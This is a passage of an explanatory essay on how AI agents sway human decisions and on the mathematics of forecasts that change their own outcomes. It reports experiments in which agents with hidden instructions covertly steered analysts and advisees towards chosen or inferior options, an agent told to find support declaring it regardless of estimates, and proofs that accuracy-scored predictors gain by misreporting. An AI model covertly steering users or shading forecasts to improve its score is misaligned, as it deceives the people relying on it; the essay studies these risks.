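Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed every lean were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

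People don't usually credit a colleague when explaining why they chose a statistical method, so the 15 per cent figure doesn't prove that the others were unaware of the agent's influence. A person who had been properly convinced by a good argument would also repeat it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. In either case, a manager who read the justifications would have found sensible reasons and no sign that a coin flip had selected them.

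Participants who claimed the recommendation as their own were partly right, because the agent's direct steering had little clear effect on it. But they could overlook how much the agent had already determined.

The order of events helps explain why. In 77 per cent of decisions (the same figure by coincidence), the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and the researchers think many participants had no opinion yet. In 39 per cent, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick compares the effect to anchoring on the first number mentioned in a meeting.

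The agent often swayed participants who already had an opinion. When it argued for the opposite side, they switched 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent when it agreed with them.

Neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the influence, 凤凰网 reports. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between beginners and veterans. Still, there is good reason to expect expertise to help less here than it does with errors. In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals use one AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, which can catch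 invalid solutions. Such checking would not have exposed the Greenfields agent, because its proposals were valid.

Experts may also be worse at admitting that they were influenced. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued a house after seeing a listing price that the researchers had manipulated. The price swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

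### The benefits of using the agent

Severe flaws in method or code appeared in 6 per cent of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55 per cent of those done without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without AI. All 50 people in the main trial had an agent, so this comparison involves a separate set of analyses. Unless people were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, differences in skill or motivation could account for some of the gap in flaws, though probably not for most of a gap that large.

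A cooperative that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would therefore get analyses that reflected the analysts' own choices, but more than half of them might be badly flawed. Standard quality checks would strongly favour the agent, because they measure errors and the agent reduced them. The checks would not reveal that the agent had also chosen the measure of success.

### How far the result reaches

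The main reason not to apply the 86 per cent figure to ordinary use is that the agent had hidden instructions to pick a side and argue for it. The unmodified agent might do so less often or less firmly, but it also has preferences. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same task, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The trial shows that analysts tend to adopt an agent's preference when it advocates one, but neither the trial nor the repeated runs measure how strongly the default preferences steer people. A researcher could estimate that by randomly assigning analysts one of two unmodified models whose usual choices differ.

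The experiment also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analytical work. An experienced agricultural economist would probably be harder to influence. No farm would lose its adviser because of a participant's report, and Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task low in stakes and fairly neutral in values. Lasser suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the machine's bias agrees with their own. If so, the leans would affect a minister deciding about abortion law less than an analyst choosing a weighting scheme, though ministers often receive estimates whose weighting schemes someone else has chosen.

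Other recent experiments suggest that the effect does not depend on this task. In September 2026 Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published a trial with 233 people, which the physician Azra Bihorac summarises in *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). Participants rated four options in a financial or emotional decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, then talked to an AI adviser and rated the options again. Some advisers had a hidden instruction that awarded 100 points for persuading the user to prefer a particular inferior option and nothing for the best one.

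Those advisers raised the odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants still called these advisers helpful. Giving an adviser established techniques of psychological influence did not reliably add to the effect, which fits the Greenfields result that a one-sided case is enough. The decisions were hypothetical here too. Sabour and colleagues could say that the advice made people's preferences worse because they had designed one option to be best, whereas Herdagdelen and colleagues can say only that the advice in the Greenfields experiment changed preferences.

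A third experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, involved even less argument. As Requarth describes it, participants wrote essays on disputed subjects such as the death penalty while an autocomplete tool offered biased suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position. Most didn't notice, and many called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards made a difference.

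### Many users of one model

In the Greenfields trial, the agent steered different analysts in different directions according to coin flips, so its influence roughly cancelled out across the group. But a model's default leanings would push all its users the same way.

Suppose two analysts work separately on four independent decisions, each with two options. Without help, each analyst would be equally likely to choose either option, so they would make the same four choices 1 time in 16. If their agents share the same leans and each analyst follows them 86 per cent of the time, the analysts agree on any one decision with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76 per cent, and on all four about a third of the time. A cooperative that hired both to check each other would see their agreement as confirmation, although much of it would come from the shared model. The researchers warn of this "false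 consensus", and 凤凰网 reports that they fear it could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

How uniform the AI models are depends on what a researcher measures. Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code, running the slightly older Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's agent Codex each analyse the immigration data 20 times, with no human involved. Both agents used a range of methods. Codex's methods varied about as much as the human teams' did, and Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human ones. Their analyses still showed signs of uniformity. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95 per cent of its runs, and when the two agents combined several survey questions into one scale, their results differed from the human ones in the same direction.

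These results can be consistent with the 91 per cent figure. An agent that runs 53 models can report a wide range, but the Greenfields task required one choice at each step. An agent might explore widely and still make the same main choice every time. The tasks and model versions also differed.

Alizadeh and colleagues found a different weak point, the step from estimates to a conclusion. When they prompted the agents to hold an anti-immigration view, the agents changed their methods, but their estimates and conclusions did not shift overall. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared support in 90 per cent of its runs, up from 10 per cent, though its estimates stayed nearly the same. It had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. In the Greenfields trial, by contrast, the leans worked mainly through the choice of methods. One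 likely reason for the difference is that most models of the immigration data gave an effect indistinguishable from zero, so changing the method seldom changed the answer, whereas in Greenfields it evidently did.

The beliefs agents are told to hold can matter more in other settings. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports tests in political science, public health, psychology and biology, where agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The agents tried different analyses and tended to report the ones that suited their assigned beliefs.

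Whoever writes a shared agent's instructions could use this deliberately. Lasser imagines governments steering the work of whole organisations through the standing instructions for their staff's AI assistants, and asks whether citizens might one day vote on those instructions. An instruction to prefer cost-based measures would affect thousands of reports without ordering any official to reach a particular conclusion. If the government published the instruction, opponents could at least object to it. A model's unstated defaults could have a similar effect without anyone choosing them.

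### What carries over to a forecaster

A system that reports only probabilities would not have given participants the arguments that 77 per cent of them repeated, or tried to talk anyone out of a position. A large part of the 72-point effect may have come from this advocacy, but the trial can't show how much because every participant had an agent that advocated.

But a forecaster has to settle many of the same questions before it gives a number. Suppose the Greenfields board asks how likely it is that the advisory service will raise productivity by at least 3 per cent. If the board hasn't said what it means by productivity, the forecaster must choose a definition. It might answer 80 per cent for yield per hectare and 30 per cent for yield per unit of cost. Both forecasts could be honest and well calibrated, yet they would lead the board to opposite decisions. Later harvests could show whether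 each probability was reasonable, but not which one the board should have used.

The board can avoid some of this by defining its terms first, or by asking for forecasts on several definitions. The Greenfields participants were also free to ask about alternatives, but often they didn't. Readers may even question a bare number less than an agent's argument, because the number comes with no reasons they could dispute.

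The Greenfields design would suit a test of this. Researchers could remove the arguments so that the system reports only probabilities, and randomly assign each participant one of two default definitions of productivity, which the participant could change. The difference in recommendations between the two groups would measure how much a default definition steers people by itself.

### Proposed remedies

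Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also want software to show decision points during the work, and analysts to state their assumptions. They advise organisations to identify which decisions need a person's independent judgement and allow time for it, because a signature on a report is becoming weaker evidence that the signer made the choices in it. Turner would write standing instructions that make the agent set out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might disagree.

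The coin flips varied only which option the agent favoured, so the trial tested none of these remedies and gives only indirect evidence about asking for the user's view first. Among participants who had already taken a side, the agent's lean moved the final choice by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all decisions. Some of that difference may arise because people who form opinions early differ from others, or because their decisions were easier. Even if stating a view caused the whole difference, most of the agent's influence would remain.

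An agent that presented the case for each of two options would no longer be one-sided, though it would still choose which two to present. This would be easy to test by giving half the analysts such an agent.

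## What mathematics says about forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast can look for one that will still be right after they have reacted. The retrained hospital model's forecast of 15 per cent survival for group A was one example, because it led doctors to withhold treatment and so came true. Economists and mathematicians have worked out when such a forecast exists and when retraining will lead to it, and have shown that it can be the worst forecast available.

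### Morgenstern's objection and the 1954 answer

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, raised the problem in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (Morgenstern, 1928), a book on economic forecasting. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that a forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong. He concluded that nobody could forecast an economy with economic theory and statistics alone.

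Publishing a forecast of wheat prices can change the price it predicts. Farmers who expect a high price plant more, which brings the price down. Suppose the harvest price in dollars per tonne is 300 minus half the price farmers expected when they planted. Last year's price was $240, and without a forecast farmers expect the same again, so the price will be 300 − 120 = $180. If a forecaster publishes $180 and farmers believe it, they plant less, and the price is 300 − 90 = $210. If the forecaster had allowed for that and published $210, the price would have been 300 − 105 = $195.

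A published forecast of $200 leads to a price of 300 − 100 = $200, so it is right even though every farmer has heard it, and it needs no further correction.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, which people may act on. It proved that a correct public prediction exists under fairly general conditions. Herbert Simon proved the same for election polls that year. In the wheat example, the correct private prediction is $180 and the correct public one is $200.

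Simon's case is the easiest to prove. Voters who hear a poll may flock to the leader or rally to the candidate who is behind. Let f(p) be the share of the vote a candidate gets after a pollster announces a share of p. This f is the reaction function. Both p and f(p) lie between 0 and 1. Assume that f is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, and define

g(p) = f(p) − p.

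At p = 0, g equals f(0), which is at least zero. At p = 1, g equals f(1) − 1, which is at most zero. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g equals zero at some p from 0 to 1. At that point f(p) = p, so the announced forecast is correct.

The graph of f fits inside a square with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the result equals the forecast. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

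The proof refutes the claim that public forecasts must fail, but it doesn't show how to find the correct forecast, which could exist without any forecaster ever discovering it. To calculate $200, the forecaster had to know how farmers respond to an expected price and how much weight they would give the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out how much information this takes. If farmers gave equal weight to the forecast and last year's price, the correct forecast would be $192, and publishing $200 would produce a price of $190.

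Jordan (1980) modeled markets under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events* and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Reactions that jump

The proof also fails if people act on a cutoff. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50 per cent, and one pupil has a 40 per cent chance without help and a 60 per cent chance with it. A forecast below 50 gets her the help and raises her chance to 60, while a forecast of 50 or more leaves her chance at 40. No forecast can be correct, because the curve jumps at 50 over the diagonal, where the forecast equals the actual chance.

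Such jumps are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that they arise whenever decision makers choose actions by comparing a prediction with a threshold, as the sentencing form in Virginia and the risk labels in Wisconsin encouraged officials to do. A forecast can still be correct when there is a cutoff. For example, the hospital treated only patients with a predicted survival above 50 per cent, and the forecast of 15 per cent for group A was correct.

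### Three correct forecasts for the same bank

When people copy one another, there may be several correct forecasts. Suppose a respected forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will fail, and the actual probability becomes

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9 × (3p² − 2p³).

Depositors mostly ignore a low forecast and mostly panic at a high one, so the curve is S-shaped. It crosses the diagonal at about 6, 50 and 94 per cent, and each of these forecasts would be correct once announced.

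The forecasts of 6, 50 and 94 per cent differ in what happens after a small mistake. Suppose a forecaster covers many similar banks, announces one probability of failure for all of them, counts the share that fail, and announces that share next time. If the first announcement is 45 per cent, the next ones are 43, 41, 38, 34, 29 and 24, and they keep falling until they reach 6. If the first is 55, they climb to 94. The forecasts of 6 and 94 per cent are therefore stable, and the forecast of 50 is unstable.

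The slope of f determines whether errors near a fixed point shrink or grow, because the next error is roughly the slope times the current one. The slope is 0.3 at the two outer points, so errors shrink there, and 1.35 at the middle point, so they grow. In the wheat example the slope is −0.5, so each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction.

The forecaster ends up with an accurate forecast from either starting point, but 88 more banks in every hundred fail if the first guess was 55 instead of 45. Nothing about the banks was different. (One design proposed for AI predictors would report all the fixed points instead of picking one.)

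Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If hermits dominate strongly enough to make a continuous reaction curve fall throughout, it can cross the rising diagonal only once, so only one public forecast can be correct. Among trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one was possible, so the difficulty is getting people to believe the forecast.

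### Stable and optimal models

Most AI predictors score many people instead of announcing one number. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the theory for this case in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Juan Perdomo later led the study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings.

Let θ stand for the numbers that specify a model, such as the weights it gives to income and past debts. After a lender deploys the model, its customers' records follow a probability distribution D(θ). A different model would have led to different interest rates and so to different records. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a record z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the records it helps to produce:

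PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the first model induces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A lender checks stability by comparing every model on the same data, but has to check optimality by comparing each model on the data it would itself induce. A model that is stable in this sense is a fixed point of retraining, but retraining from a nearby model may still move away from it, as it did from the 50 per cent forecast for the banks.

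Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a lender with two equally large groups of applicants. If the model had no influence, 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B would repay. But applicants with higher predicted repayment get cheaper loans, so each percentage point of predicted repayment above 50 raises actual repayment by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

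| | Predicted repayment, A and B | Actual repayment, A and B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions that are off by almost 7 points. Its total error is still lower, because extreme predictions push both groups closer to certainty, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. These predictions also cause more defaults in Group B.

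Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk, which they call learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use,

PR(θ) = (loss of θ on data from φ) + (change in that loss when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ)).

Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the second. When the lender switches from the stable model to the optimal one, the error on existing data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Once repayments shift, the error falls to 0.1833. An engineer who tested the optimal model only on existing data would reject it.

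"Optimal" here means most accurate, and the most accurate forecast may be bad for the people concerned. For group A at the hospital, the forecast of 15 per cent survival is both stable and optimal. A forecast of 51 per cent would get these patients treated, and 40 per cent of them would survive, but the forecast's squared error would be about 0.25 instead of 0.13. If the hospital wants its model to account for lives saved, the hospital has to include them in the loss function.

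### Where repeated retraining leads

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new records, fit the best model to those records and deploy that. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if people's reactions to the model are weak enough relative to two properties of the loss. They proved this by considering two models whose parameters are a distance d apart.

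1. The data are *ε-sensitive*, which means that the two models' data distributions are at most εd apart. The measure of distance is roughly how far one would have to move the records, on average, to turn one data set into the other.
2. The loss is *β-smooth*, which means that moving a record by some distance changes the gradient of the loss by at most β times that distance. The two average gradients therefore differ by at most βεd.
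3. The loss is *γ-strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and has a single clear minimum. A change of βεd in the gradient can move that minimum by at most βεd/γ.

Each round of retraining therefore leaves the two models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If ε is less than γ/β, this ratio is below 1, and every starting model approaches the same stable model. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9 per cent of the initial distance.

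A single forecast of house prices shows how this works. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite evidence that the property site Zillow's price predictions affect what houses sell for. Suppose a site forecasts an average price θ for a town, and the actual average becomes a + bθ. The forecast with the lowest squared error on the latest sales is their average, so retraining gives

θ(t+1) = a + bθ(t).

A forecast that no longer changes satisfies θ = a + bθ, which gives θ = a/(1 − b). Each round multiplies the distance from this value by b. For the loss ½(z − θ)², both β and γ equal 1 and the sensitivity is |b|, so the general condition becomes |b| < 1.

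If a is $120,000 and b is 0.6, the limit is 120,000/0.4 = $300,000. A site that starts at $200,000 will publish $240,000, then $264,000, then $278,400. The next table compares four towns where $300,000 is the correct forecast and the site starts at $310,000 (all prices in thousands):

| a | b | Next three forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.6 | 306, 303.6, 302.2 | Approaches 300 |
| 450 | −0.5 | 295, 302.5, 298.8 | Approaches 300 from alternating sides |
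| −60 | 1.2 | 312, 314.4, 317.3 | Moves away |
| 660 | −1.2 | 288, 314.4, 282.7 | Swings more and more widely |

A negative b could arise if a high forecast persuaded so many owners to sell that prices fell.

When b is 1.2, every extra $1,000 in the forecast adds $1,200 to the price. The site's forecast is always a little too low, so its engineers would see a model lagging behind a rising market. They might well retrain it more often, which would make prices rise faster. Prices can't rise forever, because buyers run out of money. At that point the reaction function bends, and retraining may settle at a higher fixed point, as it did at 94 per cent for the banks.

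Cautious updating helps in only one of the two bad cases. If the site moves its forecast only halfway to the latest average each time, the forecasts for b = −1.2 go from 310 to 299 to 300.1. For b = 1.2 they still climb, but more slowly.

A forecaster who knew a and b could immediately announce $300,000 in all four towns. This forecast is also optimal, because in this example the forecast changes the average price but not how widely individual prices vary around it. So when retraining fails to converge, an accurate forecast may still exist.

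Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive to the data, and the data are not too sensitive to the model. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. Take the loss ½θ² − zθ, which is the squared-error loss ½(z − θ)² minus a bonus of ½z² for large outcomes, and suppose that deploying θ produces z = 0.75θ. Retraining sets θ equal to the latest z, so θ shrinks towards 0. But the performative risk is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −¼θ², which is highest at 0. Retraining misses this because it treats z as fixed, when a larger θ would have produced a larger z.

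The firm would not see the problem in its own data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the records a stable model produces never contradict it.

### Calibrated forecasts that predict nothing

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question without assuming that the reaction to a forecast is continuous. He proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even without knowing the reaction function, if outcomes are bounded and the predictions affect only the outcomes, not the facts used to make the predictions.

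One suitable algorithm, K29, keeps a tally of its past errors, giving more weight to those it made with similar forecasts. The tally at a given number is positive if forecasts near it have been too low and negative if they have been too high. The algorithm picks a number where the tally is zero, or it forecasts 1 if the tally there is positive or 0 if the tally there is negative, so a new error can't add to an existing bias. After n rounds, the final predictor picks one of the n past prediction rules at random for each forecast. The bound on its error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data, as in ordinary statistics.

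Choosing forecasts at random avoids the problem created by the school's cutoff. Given many pupils like the one in the example, the school could randomly assign half of them a forecast of 49.9 per cent and the rest a forecast of 50 per cent. The first group get help and 60 per cent of them graduate, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Half the pupils graduate overall, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated when rounded to whole percentages, but a meaningless difference of 0.1 percentage points has decided which pupils got help.

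Perdomo's example shows how poor a calibrated forecast can be. Suppose the actual probability is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. No single forecast is correct. A predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event happens half the time, and the squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If the predictor always forecast 0, the event would happen 1 per cent of the time, and the squared error would be only 0.01.

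Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. This follows if accuracy is the only goal, but accuracy does not determine which way to steer. Suppose an event happens 1 per cent of the time if the predictor always announces 0, and 99 per cent of the time if it always announces 1. Both policies have a squared error of 0.01, but if the event is a bank failure, 98 more banks in every hundred fail under the second. Perdomo notes that developers can choose a loss function that favours a particular outcome. That would settle which way to steer, but the predictor would no longer be neutral between outcomes.

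### Performative power

A predictor can exploit its influence only as far as people respond to it. *Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, defines a measure of this. For each change a firm could make to its system, take the average distance between people's data with and without the change. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages:

P = max over actions f of (1/N) × Σ E[ distance( z(u), z_f(u) ) ],

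where the sum runs over N people, z(u) is person u's data now, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. (The formal definition uses a supremum, which covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.)

Suppose a navigation service has 1,000 users, and the distance is 1 if a driver changes route and 0 otherwise. If the service could make at most 300 of them switch between a bridge and a tunnel by changing its forecasts, its power over them is 0.3.

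The measure adds up distances, so movements in opposite directions don't cancel. It would detect an effect like the one in the Dane County trial, where the risk score changed which defendants had to pay cash bail but not the overall share who had to pay it.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with low performative power can't do much better than it would by ordinary learning from the data it observes. In their model of a market, a monopoly can have a lot of this power, and personalised decisions increase it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none, because customers won't make an effort to satisfy one firm if the other will serve them anyway. Morgenstern had already noted that a monopoly forecast would have a different effect from several competing ones.

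The result about competition doesn't carry over easily to AI forecasters, because it depends on customers being able to escape a firm's demands by going elsewhere. A depositor can ignore a gloomy forecast about his bank, but he still loses if the other depositors believe it. Switching between competing services also makes little difference if they run the same underlying model.

Hardt and colleagues propose estimating how much an item's on-screen position in a recommender system changes what people click, and combining these effects across users. This gives a lower bound on the firm's influence over users, since the firm may also influence them in other ways.

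### Assumptions behind the results

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the assumptions researchers have made in studying forecasts that change their own outcomes. In the basic theory, people react to each model as if it were the first. Real depositors remember the last false alarm and may believe the next forecast less, so the way they react can change while the forecaster is still trying to learn it. Lucas's critique of economic models raised a similar problem. Some later versions of the theory include memory or a loss of trust, but they need other assumptions.

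The basic theory also assumes that the model causes every change in the data. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes caused by the model from external ones, such as an ageing population that alters a hospital's mix of patients. A hospital sees only the combined effect, and may not see the model's share until long after deployment.

Another common assumption is that reactions are smooth, but cutoffs break it. Assuming strong convexity is also a problem, because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity by changing the assumptions about how the data respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the new condition concerns how people react to a model's predictions rather than to its parameters. This is more realistic for a bank's customers, who never see the parameters.

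Theories of how people game a scoring system often assume that everyone responds rationally, with full knowledge of the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if even a small fraction of people don't respond strategically, there may be no stable model.

The proofs assume these conditions and can't show that any actual population meets them. The experiment in the original 2020 paper doesn't show this either, because it started from real data but simulated people's responses to the model.

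A firm can check whether its model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether the two models match. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to establish because the firm would need to know how every alternative model would perform on the data that would result from using it. Ordinary records contain only data from models the firm has already used.

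Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the extra error from fitting a model to data collected under old predictions. In their simplest case, outcomes change linearly with predictions, with strength α, and the extra squared error is α²d², where d is the typical difference between the old and new predictions. If α is 0.6 and new house-price forecasts differ from the old ones by $10,000, a model of sale prices fitted to the old records will be off by a further $6,000.

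A firm can estimate the reaction function by varying its forecasts at random. This is acceptable for house-price forecasts if the variations are small. But to learn how depositors react to a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of failure, someone would have to announce that figure about a bank that might otherwise be safe.

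## What a predictor graded on accuracy is rewarded for

In the lending example, the model that exaggerated had the lowest squared error. Forecasters normally use squared error because it rewards honesty, but that reward depends on the forecast having no effect on the event, and the lender's forecasts do affect it.

### Why honesty scores best for a rain forecast

For probabilities, squared error usually goes by the name of Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. A forecaster who announces a probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Announcing 30 per cent gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Announcing 50 per cent gives 0.25, and announcing zero gives 0.30. In general, if the true probability is q,

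expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is highest when q is one half. Since the forecaster can't change the weather, they can minimize the loss only by announcing p = q.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities it believes. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is strictly proper. Counting right and wrong answers is not, because a forecaster who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely would score just as well by announcing 100 per cent. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) uses this point to explain why developers now train AI forecasters with proper scores.

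Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't affect events. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

### When the forecast changes the event

If the event responds to the forecast, its probability is f(p), the reaction function, and the formula becomes

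expected loss = f(p)(1 − 2p) + p².

Suppose a rating agency announces the probability that a company will default on its debts. Lenders charge more when the figure is high, so the actual probability becomes f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 40 per cent, because announcing it makes the chance of default exactly 40 per cent. But the expected loss is

(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.1p,

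which is lowest at p = 0.

| Announced | Actual chance of default | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The agency scores best by announcing that the company can't default, even though the company then defaults 20 per cent of the time. This forecast is neither honest nor self-fulfilling, but it improves the agency's score because it removes 0.08 of uncertainty and adds only 0.04 of error.

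The false forecast reduces defaults in this case, but a false forecast can also increase them. If f(p) is 0.3 + 0.5p instead, the honest forecast is 60 per cent and the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p. Because the score rewards whichever outcome is easier to predict, the agency now scores best by announcing certain default, which raises the default rate from 60 to 80 per cent.

Changing the scoring rule can reverse the direction in which a predictor steers the outcome. Suppose the agency's client uses the Brier score but adds a bonus of one point whenever the company defaults. The new rule is still strictly proper, because a similar bonus for rain would make no difference to a weather forecaster, who can't affect the rain. But with the original f(p), the agency's expected score is now (0.2 + 0.5p) − (0.2 + 0.1p) = 0.4p, so its best report is 100 per cent. This would lead to a default rate of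 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under the Brier score alone, even though both rules reward honest rain forecasts equally well.

A little calculus shows why honesty usually loses. If f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, the slope of the expected loss is

f′(p)(1 − 2p) + 2(p − f(p)).

When the forecast is honest, p equals f(p), so only f′(p)(1 − 2p) remains. Unless that term is zero, the forecaster can lower the loss by moving the forecast slightly in one direction. The term is zero only if f is flat there, so that small changes in the forecast have no effect, or if p is one half, where uncertainty peaks and so barely changes. Even an honest forecast of 50 per cent is a local best only if the slope of f there is below one half. For the bank whose S-shaped reaction function had a slope of 1.35 at 50 per cent, a forecaster could lower the loss by moving the forecast either way.

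Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent also scores best. This holds even when only one honest forecast exists and the forecaster's influence is dampened.

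### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's influence. Let L be the steepest slope of f, so that one extra point in the forecast moves the event's probability by at most L points. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound works out as

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|.

If L is 0.1, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 5 percentage points. If L is 0.5, as it is for the rating agency, the forecast may be off by up to 25 points, and the agency's was off by 20. The logarithmic score leads to a smaller error because it penalises a forecast of zero without limit if the event then happens. Under that score, the agency would score best by announcing about 18 per cent, and about 29 per cent of companies would default, an error of about 11 points.

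The team also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with 948 randomly generated reaction functions. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. Real reaction functions may be nothing like random ones, so we can't infer from these figures how badly an actual forecaster would misreport.

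With two outcomes, a specially designed proper scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes, but it makes accuracy much more important for some forecasts than for others. The proof uses a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast. If L is 0.5 and the error must stay below 2 points, the penalty for a small misreport is about 65 times as large near 67 per cent as near 50 per cent. Keeping the error below 1 point requires a ratio above 4,000. A model trained this way would gain little from making accurate forecasts near 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that keeps the error this small has a similar defect.

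Even this fails with three outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's score in an election rises as candidate A becomes more certain to win. Shifting a few points of the forecast from B to C barely changes the score directly, but if the shift sends voters to A, the score rises. No proper scoring rule can prevent this for every way voters might react, and for small L the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to L.

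Even under a rule that forced near-perfect honesty, the forecaster would still prefer some honest forecasts to others. For the bank with three correct forecasts (6, 50 and 94 per cent), the expected losses from honest forecasts under the Brier score are about 0.06, 0.25 and 0.06. The forecaster therefore scores better at either extreme than in the middle, and equally well whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

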